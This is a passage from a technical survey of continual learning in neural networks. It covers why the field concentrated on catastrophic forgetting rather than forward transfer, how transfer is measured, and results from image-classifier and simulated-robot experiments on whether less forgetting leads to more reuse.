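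Researchers still described the field this way in 2026. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, write that most existing methods deal only with forgetting and ignore transfer, and Meng and colleagues made a similar point the same year. Wang and colleagues were introducing their own transfer method, which gave them a reason to stress the gap. None of these sources counts how many papers try to improve transfer, so the claim that most of them don't is a judgement, though a fairly consistent one, by people who know the field.

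### Benchmarks made by splitting a dataset

The best-documented cause is how researchers build their tests. The standard method is to split a labelled dataset into tasks. Mendez and Eaton give the example of CIFAR-100, which researchers commonly divide at random into 20 tasks of five classes each. Mitchell and colleagues say that researchers chose such setups because they are simple, transparent and easy to reproduce. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) adds that these setups allowed quick experiments with the large image collections already available in computer vision.

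Splitting a dataset produces a stream of tasks with clear boundaries and a correct answer for every example, but the tasks have no known parts in common. One task might consist of apples, bicycles, castles, sharks and wolves, and the next of five equally unrelated classes. The tasks surely share something, such as edges and textures, but nobody has specified what, so nobody can check whether a learner found it. Mendez and Eaton similarly argue that these benchmarks probably involve composition, but that researchers cannot analyse it there.

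The class-incremental version usually also has a rule that a class never returns once its turn is over. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* traces many of the setup's problems to this rule. Networks forget less each time they cycle through the same tasks, so a stream without repetition makes forgetting look worse than it would be in settings where earlier classes recur.

Researchers then adapted their methods to the tests. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of iCaRL, a well-known replay method that fills its memory with examples whose average lies close to the average of their class. This works if every image belongs to one class, but it fails for facial expressions, which researchers often describe by twelve muscle regions that can each be active or inactive. Treating every combination as a class gives $2^{12} = 4096$ classes, and with 32 regions the number passes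 four billion, far more than there are images to average.

Another of their examples is a robot that pushes a closed box whose contents shift its centre of mass. The robot has to work out from the box's movement where to push. The centre of mass can lie anywhere within a range, so there are no separate tasks to protect from one another, and what the robot learns about one box should help with similar boxes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some forgetting is desirable here, because a robot that keeps all its old answers fixed cannot correct the ones it learned from too little data.

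Their example from the strategy game StarCraft II is the most relevant to reuse. A player can win early by rushing small units called zerglings into an undefended base. Opponents know this and arrange their buildings as a wall, so the rush seldom happens, but the threat shapes nearly every game. Human players remember this principle, whereas a replay memory stores particular situations, and games between strong players would include few successful rushes against an open base. A learner could therefore retain its stored games well and still lack the knowledge that would help it most in new ones. A benchmark that tests only whether a learner remembers the labels of old images would not detect this gap.

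### Memory as the defining limit

Researchers also made limited memory part of the problem's definition. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) requires bounded memory and computation at every step and lists learning without stored raw data as a goal. *Continual Learning* (2020), a work on replay, requires the memory to hold fewer examples than the learner has seen. It describes the problem as "of scarce interest" to the field if every example fits in memory, because the learner could always retrain from scratch.

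Thrun's shoe experiment would fail this requirement because the learner had every earlier image. Thrun asked whether old images help with a new object, and that question does not depend on how many images the learner can store. Once the definition ruled out full storage, the hard part of the problem became forgetting as little as possible, and a method that used complete records to learn faster no longer counted as a solution.

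Both definitions limit computation as well as memory. Verwimp and colleagues' count suggests that in practice researchers enforced only the memory limit.

### Causes that are harder to document

These researchers may also have chosen forgetting because it is easier to measure and to fight, but this is an inference, since none of them gives that reason. Measuring backward transfer takes only one more test of the old task in the same training run. Measuring how much earlier tasks helped with a new one takes a second training run without them. If each comparison uses a fresh model, a stream of 20 tasks needs up to 19 extra runs.

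The same asymmetry makes it easier to design methods that protect old tasks. A researcher already has an old task's data or the weights learned on it, and can turn them into a replay loss or a penalty. There is no equally obvious loss for tasks that have not arrived.

Transfer would be especially useful in reinforcement learning, where data are hard to collect and a head start helps a lot. But Ring (2005), in *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, observed that research on transfer mostly concerned supervised learning, and that most research on reinforcement learning assumed an unchanging world. Mendez and Eaton describe similar difficulties in later work. Exploring a new task can badly damage the knowledge stored in the shared weights, and replay is difficult because the stored experience came from an older version of the agent's behaviour. Many experiments covered only two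 or three tasks and let the agent return to earlier ones. Even so, penalty-based methods did little better than separate agents.

There was also no standard test. Most researchers built their own, and Mendez and Eaton say that these ad hoc evaluations slowed progress. From about 2017 others created shared collections of robot and game tasks, but it is often still unclear what an agent could carry from one of these tasks to another. The slow progress is documented, and it plausibly pushed researchers towards image classification, though the convenience of split datasets may have been enough to draw them there.

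Mendez and Eaton's last explanation is that learning compositional networks automatically "seemed hopeless" until a few years before their survey. A learner has to discover the modules and their arrangement together, because it can't judge either until the other is reasonably good. Mendez and Eaton say only that this "likely" drove lifelong-learning researchers away, and they cite no one who left for that reason. This difficulty could explain why modular methods were scarce, but not why transfer in general was neglected, because Thrun's methods transferred knowledge without modules in 1996.

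### Transfer research that did exist

Researchers have not entirely neglected forward transfer. The matrix of accuracies in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 2017 paper on gradient episodic memory includes the score on each task before the learner has trained on it, so researchers who fill in the whole matrix report one narrow kind of forward transfer. If each task has its own output layer, that layer is still untrained at the time of this test, so the score stays near chance however useful the shared layers are.

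Some researchers also designed for transfer. Ruvolo and Eaton's ELLA, from 2013, built the solution to each task as a weighted combination of shared models. In progressive networks, from 2016, each new task gets its own network, and the earlier networks are frozen so that forgetting is impossible. The new network receives connections from the earlier ones, so it can reuse what they compute. Mendez and Eaton note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each new network needs connections from every earlier one.

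Mendez and Eaton list several later methods that choose which layers to share or which earlier tasks to learn from. Wang and colleagues discuss five neural methods that address forgetting and transfer together, including CAT, which trains a separate model to detect similar tasks. They judge the transfer weak in four of the five and say that some of these methods still cause forgetting when used to improve performance on old tasks, though they were comparing the methods with their own.

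*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, gives a different history, in which deep continual learning has focused mainly on learning robust, reusable representations. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own overview, which groups methods by whether they use penalties, changing architectures or stored examples, and describes nearly all of them by how they preserve old knowledge. Perhaps Bell and colleagues are describing what researchers hoped for, while Mendez and Eaton describe what the methods do. Many researchers would have said that they wanted both to preserve old knowledge and to learn reusable representations.

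Researchers defined forward transfer, sometimes measured it, and built methods for it throughout the period. The evidence indicates, however, that this was a minority of the work, and that researchers usually tested transfer on streams not designed to contain reusable parts. The choice of streams is the harder problem to fix with more papers of the same kind, because their results would be ambiguous. If a transfer method gains two points on a random split of CIFAR-100, it might be poor at finding shared knowledge, or there might have been only two points to gain.

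### Storage or computation

Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester and one of Verwimp's co-authors, argued in his 2025 NeurIPS invited talk, *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting*, that classical work "optimized the wrong objective" by concentrating on forgetting under unrealistic storage limits. Companies that train large models can usually keep their data, but they lack the computation to train on all of it again. Kanan wants methods that maximize retention and forward transfer per unit of computation.

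An example shows why the choice of limit matters. Suppose a company receives an equal batch of data every month, and every example takes the same compute to train on. Retraining from scratch each month means processing one batch in January, two in February and so on up to twelve in December, or 78 over the year. Training only on new data means processing 12, but the model will tend to forget. Replaying one old example for each new one brings the total to 23, because January has nothing to replay. This method can draw on all the data the company has stored and still use less than a third of the compute of full retraining. The storage limits in most of the 77 papers that Verwimp and colleagues counted would have ruled it out.

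Verwimp and colleagues mention models that took more than 10,000 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day. Forgetting remains a problem even when storage is free. Verwimp and colleagues describe a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated with news from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by 10% on the new years and rose by 5% on the old ones. If every year counts equally, the updates made the model worse overall.

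Kanan therefore still aims for retention, but disagrees with the classical work about which resource is limited. Kanan's objective also includes transfer, which brings it closer to Mendez and Eaton's. Transfer has direct value when computation is limited, because learning new data in fewer steps saves money. But this argument is about large models in data centres. Verwimp and colleagues also discuss devices that must learn on their own, sometimes for privacy. In one case, a robot vacuum cleaner had sent images from homes, some of them sensitive, back to its maker for labelling. A machine that learns at home instead has little memory and computing power, so the old storage limit still applies.

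## What counts as reusable knowledge and how it is measured

Kanan's objective includes forward transfer and Mendez and Eaton's depends on it, so both need a way to tell whether a learner has reusable knowledge. Mendez and Eaton say that such knowledge applies to both future and past tasks "without uncontrolled growth", which describes a lifelong learner's aims but doesn't provide a test. A workable test is whether knowledge gained on some tasks makes other tasks, including unforeseen ones, easier to learn or improves performance on them. Retained knowledge only has to keep the learner good at the task it came from.

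### Retention without reuse, and reuse without retention

How reusable a network's knowledge is depends on what a later learner does with it. A network that learns one task and then never changes forgets nothing, but it can't do any later task. It may still hold very reusable knowledge, because someone could attach a new output layer, train only that layer, and perhaps do much better on a later task than by training from scratch. Van de Ven and colleagues relied on this when they gave every method the same frozen image-processing layers.

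Independent training also forgets nothing, but it reuses nothing either, unless each new model receives connections from the earlier ones, as in progressive networks.

A lookup table of past answers is correct on every input it contains but doesn't help with a task whose inputs are new. The same stored examples can become reusable if a learner trains on them. For example, Thrun's network got better at recognising a shoe by training on photographs of a hat and a hammer.

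A network can also keep reusable knowledge from a task it can no longer perform. Suppose it learns to detect edges on its first task, and later training overwrites the output layer that turned edges into answers. Its score on the first task falls to chance, but its edge detectors still help with new images.

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) add to the early relearning experiments, in which networks recovered old material quickly. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, they trained networks on sequences of image tasks, then tested them on every task, past and future, after letting them adapt to a few examples of it. Plain sequential training often left accuracy on old tasks near chance, but after adaptation on five examples it came close to that of methods that had replayed old data throughout. Old tasks gained much more from the examples than unseen tasks did,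 which shows that knowledge of the old tasks survived. Whether that knowledge also helps with different tasks has to be measured separately.

### Accuracy before any training

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured forward transfer by testing each task just before the learner trains on it. They subtracted $\bar b_i$, the accuracy of the same network at its random starting weights:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar b_i\right)$$

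The invented three-task learner had an accuracy of 0.55 on task 2 and 0.60 on task 3 before it trained on each, and guessing gives 0.50. Its forward transfer is therefore $(0.05 + 0.10)/2 = +0.075$.

This measure needs no second training run, but it misses useful features when the new task has its own untrained outputs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little positive transfer when the learner knows a task only by its number. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) reports that the score stays near zero in class-incremental learning from scratch.

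Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious code, averages the accuracies on all tasks not yet trained, without subtracting a baseline. By that formula the invented learner scores $(0.55 + 0.50 + 0.60)/3 = 0.55$ instead of 0.075, and a learner that only guesses scores 0.50.

### Speed and final accuracy against a fresh learner

Transfer may also show up during training, as a new task that takes fewer steps to learn. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, measured this on a simulated robot arm that learned ten manipulation tasks, such as closing a window, and then went through the same ten again. For each task they averaged the success rate over a million training steps, which gives the area under the learning curve, and compared it with the area for a fresh learner:

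$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^{b}}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^{b}}$$

Here $\text{AUC}_i$ is the lifelong learner's average success rate while training on task $i$, and $\text{AUC}_i^{b}$ is the fresh learner's. Suppose the fresh learner improves steadily from 0 to 1, for an average of 0.5. A lifelong learner that improves twice as fast and then stays at 1 averages 0.75 and scores +0.5. One that never succeeds scores -1.

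A score below zero is negative transfer, which means earlier learning made the new task harder. The best possible score is +1, but the worst is $-\text{AUC}_i^{b}/(1-\text{AUC}_i^{b})$. If the fresh learner averages 0.9 on an easy task, the worst score is -9, so a few easy tasks that go badly can dominate an average. One method that kept all past experience for replay averaged -1.34 over the stream.

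*ARROW* (2026) points out that a score of zero is the best a learner can hope for when tasks are unrelated. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated what was achievable on their own stream by training a network on one task and then continuing on another, for every pair. Picking the best earlier source for each task gave an average of 0.46, but none of the methods they tested got above 0.20.

Their pairs included each task followed by itself, and some of those scores were low too, although one would expect almost perfect transfer. This was mainly because the agent emptied its store of recent experience at each change of task and had to collect more by acting at random. So the score depends on the training procedure as well as on what the network has learned.

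Other measures of learning speed need similar care. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) divides the number of training rounds needed to reach 90% accuracy on one experience by the number needed on the next. A ratio of 1 means no transfer only if the two experiences are equally hard. *NeuMoSync* (2026) notes that the area under a learning curve reflects both transfer and the model's own ability to learn quickly unless a baseline is subtracted.

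Reusable knowledge can also be measured by comparing a learner's accuracy after training with that of an independent model. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) does this on a CIFAR stream and reports a gain of 6.1 percentage points for its own method and 0.17 for elastic weight consolidation. Because this measure ignores speed, a learner that matched the independent model's accuracy in a tenth of the time would score zero.

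### A classifier on frozen features

A method that protects old tasks often restricts training on the new one, so its score after training reflects the restriction as well as the knowledge. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, separate the two. Before training on task $j+1$, they freeze the layers that turn an image into features, draw $k$ examples of each class of the new task, and train only a temporary linear classifier on those features. The classifier's test accuracy is $\text{Fwt}_j^k$, and they average it over the stream of $N$ tasks:

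$$\text{AvgFwt}^k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\text{Fwt}_j^k$$

They then discard the classifier, and the learner trains on the new task in its usual way.

The result is the linear classifier's raw accuracy, without subtracting the accuracy of a learner trained from scratch. A linear classifier can reach some accuracy even on random features, so the result is informative only when compared with that of another network trained on the same stream. A linear classifier may also miss knowledge that would help if the whole network could adapt.

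The term "transfer" evidently confuses specialists too. Chen and colleagues list Lopez-Paz and Ranzato among those who measured it after training on the new task, but the pair's 2017 formula uses accuracy before that training.

### How the measures disagree

The measures can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, two networks have learned several tasks and now face a new one with two possible answers. One has a strong penalty on weight changes and gets a new output layer for each task, while the other has no penalty and uses the same output layer throughout.

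| Accuracy on the new task | Fresh network | Network with penalty | Network with shared outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average during training | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The network with the penalty has by far the best features. But it gains nothing before training, scores -0.20 on speed, and ends 0.15 below the fresh network, because the penalty keeps it from using those features. The network with shared outputs scores +0.20 before training and about +0.27 on speed, but it also ends below the fresh network. Speed and final accuracy matter to somebody who must deploy the learner as is, while the last row matters more to somebody who wants to build on its features. The choice of measure also affects whether less forgetting appears to bring more transfer.

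Inamdar and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in real networks. Accuracy immediately after training was similar for all their methods, but accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed, and elastic weight consolidation did badly on long sequences. They then measured how quickly the error falls with each example, after rescaling each network's error to run from 1 at its worst to 0 at its best. By that measure, the replay methods, which reached high accuracy, adapted more slowly than plain sequential training. But the rescaling removes the level of performance, so a network whose accuracy improves from 0.20 to 0.30 gets the same score as one that improves from 0.80 to 0.90 if their curves have the same shape.

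### Counting transfer in examples

Accuracy gains are hard to compare because a gain of five points may be easy at one level of accuracy and very hard at another. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by measuring transfer as an amount of training data. They took language models pretrained on English text, trained them further on Python code, and worked out how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match them. For a model with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was equivalent to adding about a thousand times that much Python.

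This multiplier shrinks as the new task's own data grows. In the fitted formula, ten times more Python raises the amount transferred by a factor of only about 1.5, so each character of Python counts for less than a sixth as much as before. With plenty of Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Knowledge that helps a learner with little data can therefore hurt one with a lot.

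### Room for transfer

Meng and colleagues include this dependence on data in their account of transfer, which they define as whatever earlier tasks contribute while a model trains on a new task with a small, fixed number of examples. They argue that transfer requires a new task on which the model has room to improve, a compatible source task, and a carrier, which is something that brings the old knowledge into training and keeps it there.

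Headroom is the room to improve. If $S_t(N)$ is the test accuracy on task $t$ after training on $N$ of its own examples, then

$$\text{headroom}_t(N) = S_t(N_{\max}) - S_t(N)$$

where $N_{\max}$ is a generous amount, 500 examples in their experiments. On one arithmetic task, accuracy rose from 0.397 with 10 examples to 0.588 with 500, so headroom at 10 examples was 0.191. Mixing in data from a well-chosen earlier task added 0.066, about 35% of that. It brought the model to roughly where 20 examples of its own would have, twice as many as it had. This was their most favourable target, however. Across the five classification tasks the gains were usually smaller, and they turned negative once the headroom had gone.

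On a standard suite of 15 language tasks, by contrast, ten times more data raised accuracy by only about 0.02 on average, so even a very good transfer method could show little benefit there. Meng and colleagues tried fourteen ways of reusing old weights on the suite, choosing the source task with hindsight, and the best gained 0.005. An earlier run had shown gains of up to 0.96, but they traced about 97% of that to a flaw in how they evaluated merged models.

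They go further and say that headroom limits how much transfer any method can achieve. That is too strong if $N_{\max}$ is only ten times the normal budget, because the 40-million-weight model gained as much from pretraining as it would have from a thousand times more Python data. A flat curve between 50 and 500 examples may also mean that both are too few to learn the task. Headroom is still an easy check to run before testing a transfer method.

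### Why one-off reuse washes out

One way to reuse old weights is to start training on the new task from them. Meng and colleagues tested this with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the language model stays fixed. Starting from an adapter trained on a related task helped early on, but the advantage disappeared with further training. Mixing in the related task's data improved the final result, while starting from its adapter gave none of that gain.

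They then added a penalty that pulled the new weights towards the old adapter at every step, which captured about two-thirds of the gain. Their explanation is that a carrier has to act throughout training, as replayed data does. The frozen networks in a progressive network also act throughout training, since they feed into every step.

The two-thirds figure rests on small differences in accuracy, all within about 1.4 percentage points. Averaged over five tasks, accuracy was 0.4472 with the new task's data alone, 0.4526 with the penalty and 0.4547 with mixed data. A stronger penalty gave 0.4410, lower than with the new task's data alone.

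Reusing knowledge once, as a starting point for training, can have a lasting benefit. Hernandez and colleagues found that the benefit of pretraining survived training on Python until the model stopped improving. Meng and colleagues suggest that their adapters have little to pass on because the frozen base model already holds most of what the tasks share. They also judged transfer by accuracy at the end of training, whereas a measure based on the area under the learning curve would have counted the early advantage.

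### Which earlier tasks help

To see how much the source task matters, Meng and colleagues trained a model on 50 examples of each of eight varied tasks, mixed half and half with data from one of the other seven at a time. Ten of the 56 combinations showed negative transfer, meaning that the added data raised the loss on the new task. All ten involved the same three new tasks.

| Source of extra data | New task | Change in loss |
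|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic task | Another arithmetic task | -0.88 |
| Meeting summaries | Arithmetic | -0.26 |
| Science questions | Arithmetic | +0.26 |
| Arithmetic | Science questions | -0.03 |

Transfer between arithmetic and science questions was slightly positive in one direction and negative in the other. Task similarity did not reliably predict transfer, since training on meeting summaries helped one arithmetic task more than training on the other arithmetic task did.

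Training on every pair of tasks is too slow for a learner that must choose a source task when a new task arrives. Meng and colleagues instead compute a signature for each task, the average direction in which its first few batches would move the adapter from a fixed starting point. They compare two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their signatures, which is closely related to the gradient overlap that lets one task help or harm another in the two-weight model. Comparing signatures identified the best source for four of the eight tasks, including four of the five classification tasks, while a random pick would be right one time in seven. Measures of input similarity identified the best source for at most two of the eight.

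### Transfer-selective replay

Their method uses these signatures to decide which old data to replay. For each new task it works as follows.

1. The learner runs ten small batches of the new task through the model, without training, and computes the signature $g_t$.
2. It gives each old task $j$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\cos(g_j, g_t)/0.1)$. A task whose cosine is higher by 0.1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.
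3. At each of 500 training steps, it takes a batch from the new task half the time. Otherwise it picks an old task by these probabilities and takes a batch from that task's 100 stored examples.
4. It adds a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the adapter. For replayed data this is the copy saved when that old task ended. For new data it is the copy from the most similar old task.
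5. After training, it saves the new task's signature, 100 examples and a copy of the adapter.

Replay usually protects old tasks, but in this method it mainly helps with the new one. The penalty limits forgetting, and how the learner chooses the copy matters little. On the 15-task suite, final accuracy was 0.724 when the learner chose the copy by similarity, 0.715 when it chose at random, and 0.584 without the penalty.

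Meng and colleagues compared the method with plain sequential training and with replay drawn evenly from all old tasks. They used language models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, 50 examples per task, and two streams of eight tasks, one of varied tasks and one of only arithmetic tasks.

| Stream and model size | Plain: after each task | Even replay: after each task | Selective replay: after each task | Plain: at the end | Even replay: at the end | Selective replay: at the end |
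|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, 0.5 billion | 0.398 | 0.427 | 0.439 | 0.264 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Varied, 7 billion | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.670 | 0.584 | 0.656 | 0.684 |
| Arithmetic, 0.5 billion | 0.316 | 0.314 | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| Arithmetic, 7 billion | 0.587 | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.578 | 0.588 |

Selective replay had the best final accuracy in all four settings, but most of its lead over plain training came from retention. With the small model on varied tasks, it led by 0.211 at the end of the stream but by only 0.041 just after each task, before forgetting could set in. Just after each task, its lead over evenly distributed replay was consistent but small, at 0.003 to 0.016, which is about the size of the variation between runs or less. The evidence that choosing the replay source improves forward transfer over a whole stream is therefore still weak. The learner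 also stored 100 examples of each old task after training on only 50, so replay may have shown the model examples it had never trained on. This could explain some of its improvement on old tasks.

The method needs the old data, so it doesn't suit a learner that must delete it. Choosing a source also matters less when most sources are about equally good. On six pairs of tasks from a large collection of written instructions, related and unrelated data helped almost equally. The possible gain from other tasks shrinks as models grow. At 7 billion weights, even the best source added nothing on the varied tasks. Accuracy on the arithmetic tasks could still improve at that size, but the most that other tasks could add to it had fallen from 0.033 to 0.003.

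## Whether less forgetting brings more reuse

One argument for addressing forgetting first is that earlier tasks can help with a new one only through something the learner still has, such as its weights or stored examples. If later training erases that, nothing is left to reuse, so a learner that forgets less should transfer more. If this is right, research on reducing forgetting has also been research on reuse.

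The argument that less forgetting brings more reuse assumes that the knowledge that would be forgotten is useful for later tasks, that the learner has no other way to get it back, and that the method protecting it leaves the network free to use it. These assumptions can fail. Experiments on image classifiers have mostly supported the argument, while experiments on robots have often contradicted it.

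### Image classifiers that forget less

Chen and colleagues tested the argument with their measure of transfer, the accuracy of a temporary linear classifier on frozen features. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on six streams of tasks drawn from four photograph collections. In the two CLEAR streams, the classes stay the same while the photographs' dates advance from 2005 to 2014. In the other four, every task brings new classes. The learner always received the task's identity.

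The methods included plain sequential training, replay, A-GEM, a form of joint training, and FOMAML, which searches for weights that let a model improve on a task within a few training steps. Before each new task, the researchers trained the temporary classifier on 5, 10 or 20 examples of each class. They then ranked all the training runs on a stream twice, once by forgetting and once by transfer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

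| Stream | Tasks | Correlation, starting from random weights | Correlation, starting from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 0.56 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 5 tasks of 20 classes | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 10 time periods, 10 classes | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
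| CLEAR100 | 10 time periods, 100 classes | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 100 tasks of 10 classes | 0.79 to 0.85 | not tested |

Runs that forgot less usually transferred better, and 26 of the 33 correlations behind the table were above 0.5. The correlation was weakest on the superclass stream, where every task has one class from each of the same 20 broad groups. Three of the five methods that started from random weights lost between 11 and 14 points of accuracy there through forgetting, so chance could easily have changed their order.

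These correlations do not show that remembering caused the transfer. Joint training and FOMAML tended to forget least, and both trained on all the old data while learning each new task. Training on old data reduces forgetting, but it also gives the network more varied images to learn features from, which could improve transfer even if forgetting did not harm it.

A smaller test on CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because none of its methods used old data. Plain sequential training lost 32.1 points on old tasks, and elastic weight consolidation lost 22.0. With ten examples per class, the temporary classifier reached 71.6% on the features from plain training and 74.3% on those from elastic weight consolidation. With 100 examples, it reached 79.1% and 82.0%. So ten points less forgetting came with about three points more transfer, though the two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

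Chen and colleagues also report an exception, a method that started from ImageNet weights and, at each new task, trained the new output layer alone before training the whole network. It had the best transfer on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 streams, although it forgot more than FOMAML on CIFAR-10 (3.4 points against 1.4). When the researchers tested the networks on ImageNet, this method had kept more of its accuracy there than the others. They conclude that it did retain more knowledge, if the pretraining counts as an earlier task.

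That is plausible, since features learned on ImageNet should help with other photographs. But it broadens the meaning of forgetting after the fact to cover a result that did not fit. The method also used a learning rate ten times smaller than the others, which alone would keep the weights closer to their ImageNet values.

Chen and colleagues suggest that networks that forget less also keep more varied features, which makes new classes easier to separate. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker, because in networks trained from random weights, low forgetting had a correlation of about 0.8 with a score for feature variety on CLEAR100 and ImageNet but only 0.31 to 0.46 on the other four streams.

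### Robots that remember but learn slowly

Wołczyk and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks and then on the same ten again. They measured transfer by how much faster the agent learned a task than an agent starting from scratch. PackNet, one of the methods they tested, gives each task a share of the network's weights and then freezes them.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
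|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | -0.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | -0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Plain sequential training forgot nearly everything, yet no other method transferred more. The two penalties almost eliminated forgetting, but agents trained with them learned new tasks more slowly than fresh agents. PackNet forgot nothing and only matched plain training on transfer. Every method transferred less on the second pass through the tasks than on the first, even though the agent had already trained on each one. The transfer score fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for plain training and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet.

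The same experiments contain some of the best evidence that forgetting reduces transfer. The researchers picked sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which learning A helps a lot with C, while learning B helps less or does harm. An agent that kept what it learned from A should learn C at least as quickly after A and B as after A alone, but B reduced the benefit of A. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that learning new tasks faster is as good a reason to improve an agent's memory as performing well on old ones. However, B also reduced the benefit for agents with protection against forgetting, including PackNet. PackNet's weights for task A could not have changed, so its agents still had the useful knowledge but did not make full use of it.

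### Two measures on the same networks

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, since the speed score in the robot experiments includes any slowdown from protecting old tasks and their temporary classifier leaves it out.

In their own networks, trained on the CIFAR-100 stream from random weights, forgetting ranged from 3 to 26 points depending on the method, and the classifier's accuracy followed it closely. But accuracy on each task just after ordinary training ranged only from 81.0% to 82.4%. On the ImageNet stream, replay cut forgetting from 54.6 points to 27.6, while accuracy just after each task fell from 72.2% to 69.7%.

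Low forgetting and good learning of new tasks went together more closely when the tasks were closely related. On CLEAR100, where every task has the same classes, plain training reached 47.3% accuracy just after each task, joint training 50.9% and FOMAML 52.1%. The methods that forgot least also learned new tasks best, but these were again the methods that trained on all the old data.

So the image and robot results could both be right, because protection against forgetting may improve a network's features while making the network slower to learn with them.

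### What carries transfer in a robot agent

Later work on the same robot tasks, using the same speed measure, found methods that both remember and transfer, so the choice of measure does not explain everything. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) began by asking which parts of the agent matter for transfer. Their agent has two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will bring. The agent explores at the start of each task, usually by acting at random for 10,000 steps.

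One study trained an agent on 100 pairs of tasks, passing on one component at a time and resetting the rest. Passing on the critic gave an average transfer of 0.20, exploring with the old policy gave 0.09, and passing on the actor gave 0.06. Combining all three gave 0.35, the sum of their separate effects.

When the researchers froze the old critic's four hidden layers and trained only its output layer, transfer was -1.29, and the agent learned more slowly than a fresh one on all 100 pairs. Freezing only the first two layers gave -0.36, and freezing only the last two gave 0.07. In image networks, by contrast, the early layers usually carry over best. The researchers suspect that the critic learns more abstract skills, which need new connections to the inputs when the task changes. A classifier trained on frozen features would therefore be a poor guide to what these agents can reuse.

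Protecting the critic from forgetting also lowered performance in long sequences of tasks. The researchers tried behavioural cloning, which stores states from each old task and trains the actor to keep choosing the actions it chose in those states. Adding even a small constraint of the same kind to the critic reduced average success from 0.82 to 0.77. An agent needs the critic only while it is learning the current task, so making the critic remember old tasks brings little benefit.

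They then changed how the agent explores. At the start of each task, the agent tried out its policies from earlier tasks and collected its first data with whichever earned the most reward. On the stream of ten tasks repeated twice, this helped only some agents:

| Method | Forgetting | Transfer with random exploration | Transfer with the best old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
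| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.02 | -0.56 | -0.02 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.03 | -0.14 | 0.28 |
| PackNet | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Plain sequential training gained nothing from exploring with old policies, presumably because those policies no longer worked. Agents trained with penalties or cloning still had working policies and gained a lot. In this case, reducing forgetting does have to come first, since an agent can't explore with a policy it has lost. But PackNet gained little even though it forgot nothing. Elastic weight consolidation went from harming new learning to helping it with almost no change in forgetting, so the agent had kept useful knowledge all along and lacked a way to apply it.

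The best combination, cloning with the best old policy, had a final success rate of 0.87. Its transfer of 0.54 almost equals the 0.55 that the researchers estimated as achievable by always starting from the best earlier task. Part of that transfer comes from the stream's design, because in the second half the agent already has a policy for each task it faces. With ten tasks and no repeats, the old policies raised transfer only from 0.41 to 0.44, while cloning without them beat plain sequential training by 0.41 to 0.31. Cloning made no difference on pairs of tasks, so its advantage appeared only in sequences long enough for the agent to build up knowledge from several tasks.

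### Whether the features are forgotten

Forgetting would matter much less for reuse if a network that fails its old tasks still had the features it learned for them. Infinite Faculty's essay reports that several studies found interference strongest in the output layers, while earlier layers kept information about old tasks. Retraining only the output layer recovers much of the lost performance. Some researchers concluded that networks barely forget their features, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) called representation learning and catastrophic forgetting "largely separate issues".

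Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained a network on 19 tasks of five image classes each, without protection against forgetting, and held out a twentieth. They tested the features by freezing them and training a new output layer on all of a task's data. As in earlier work, this recovered much of the lost accuracy on old tasks.

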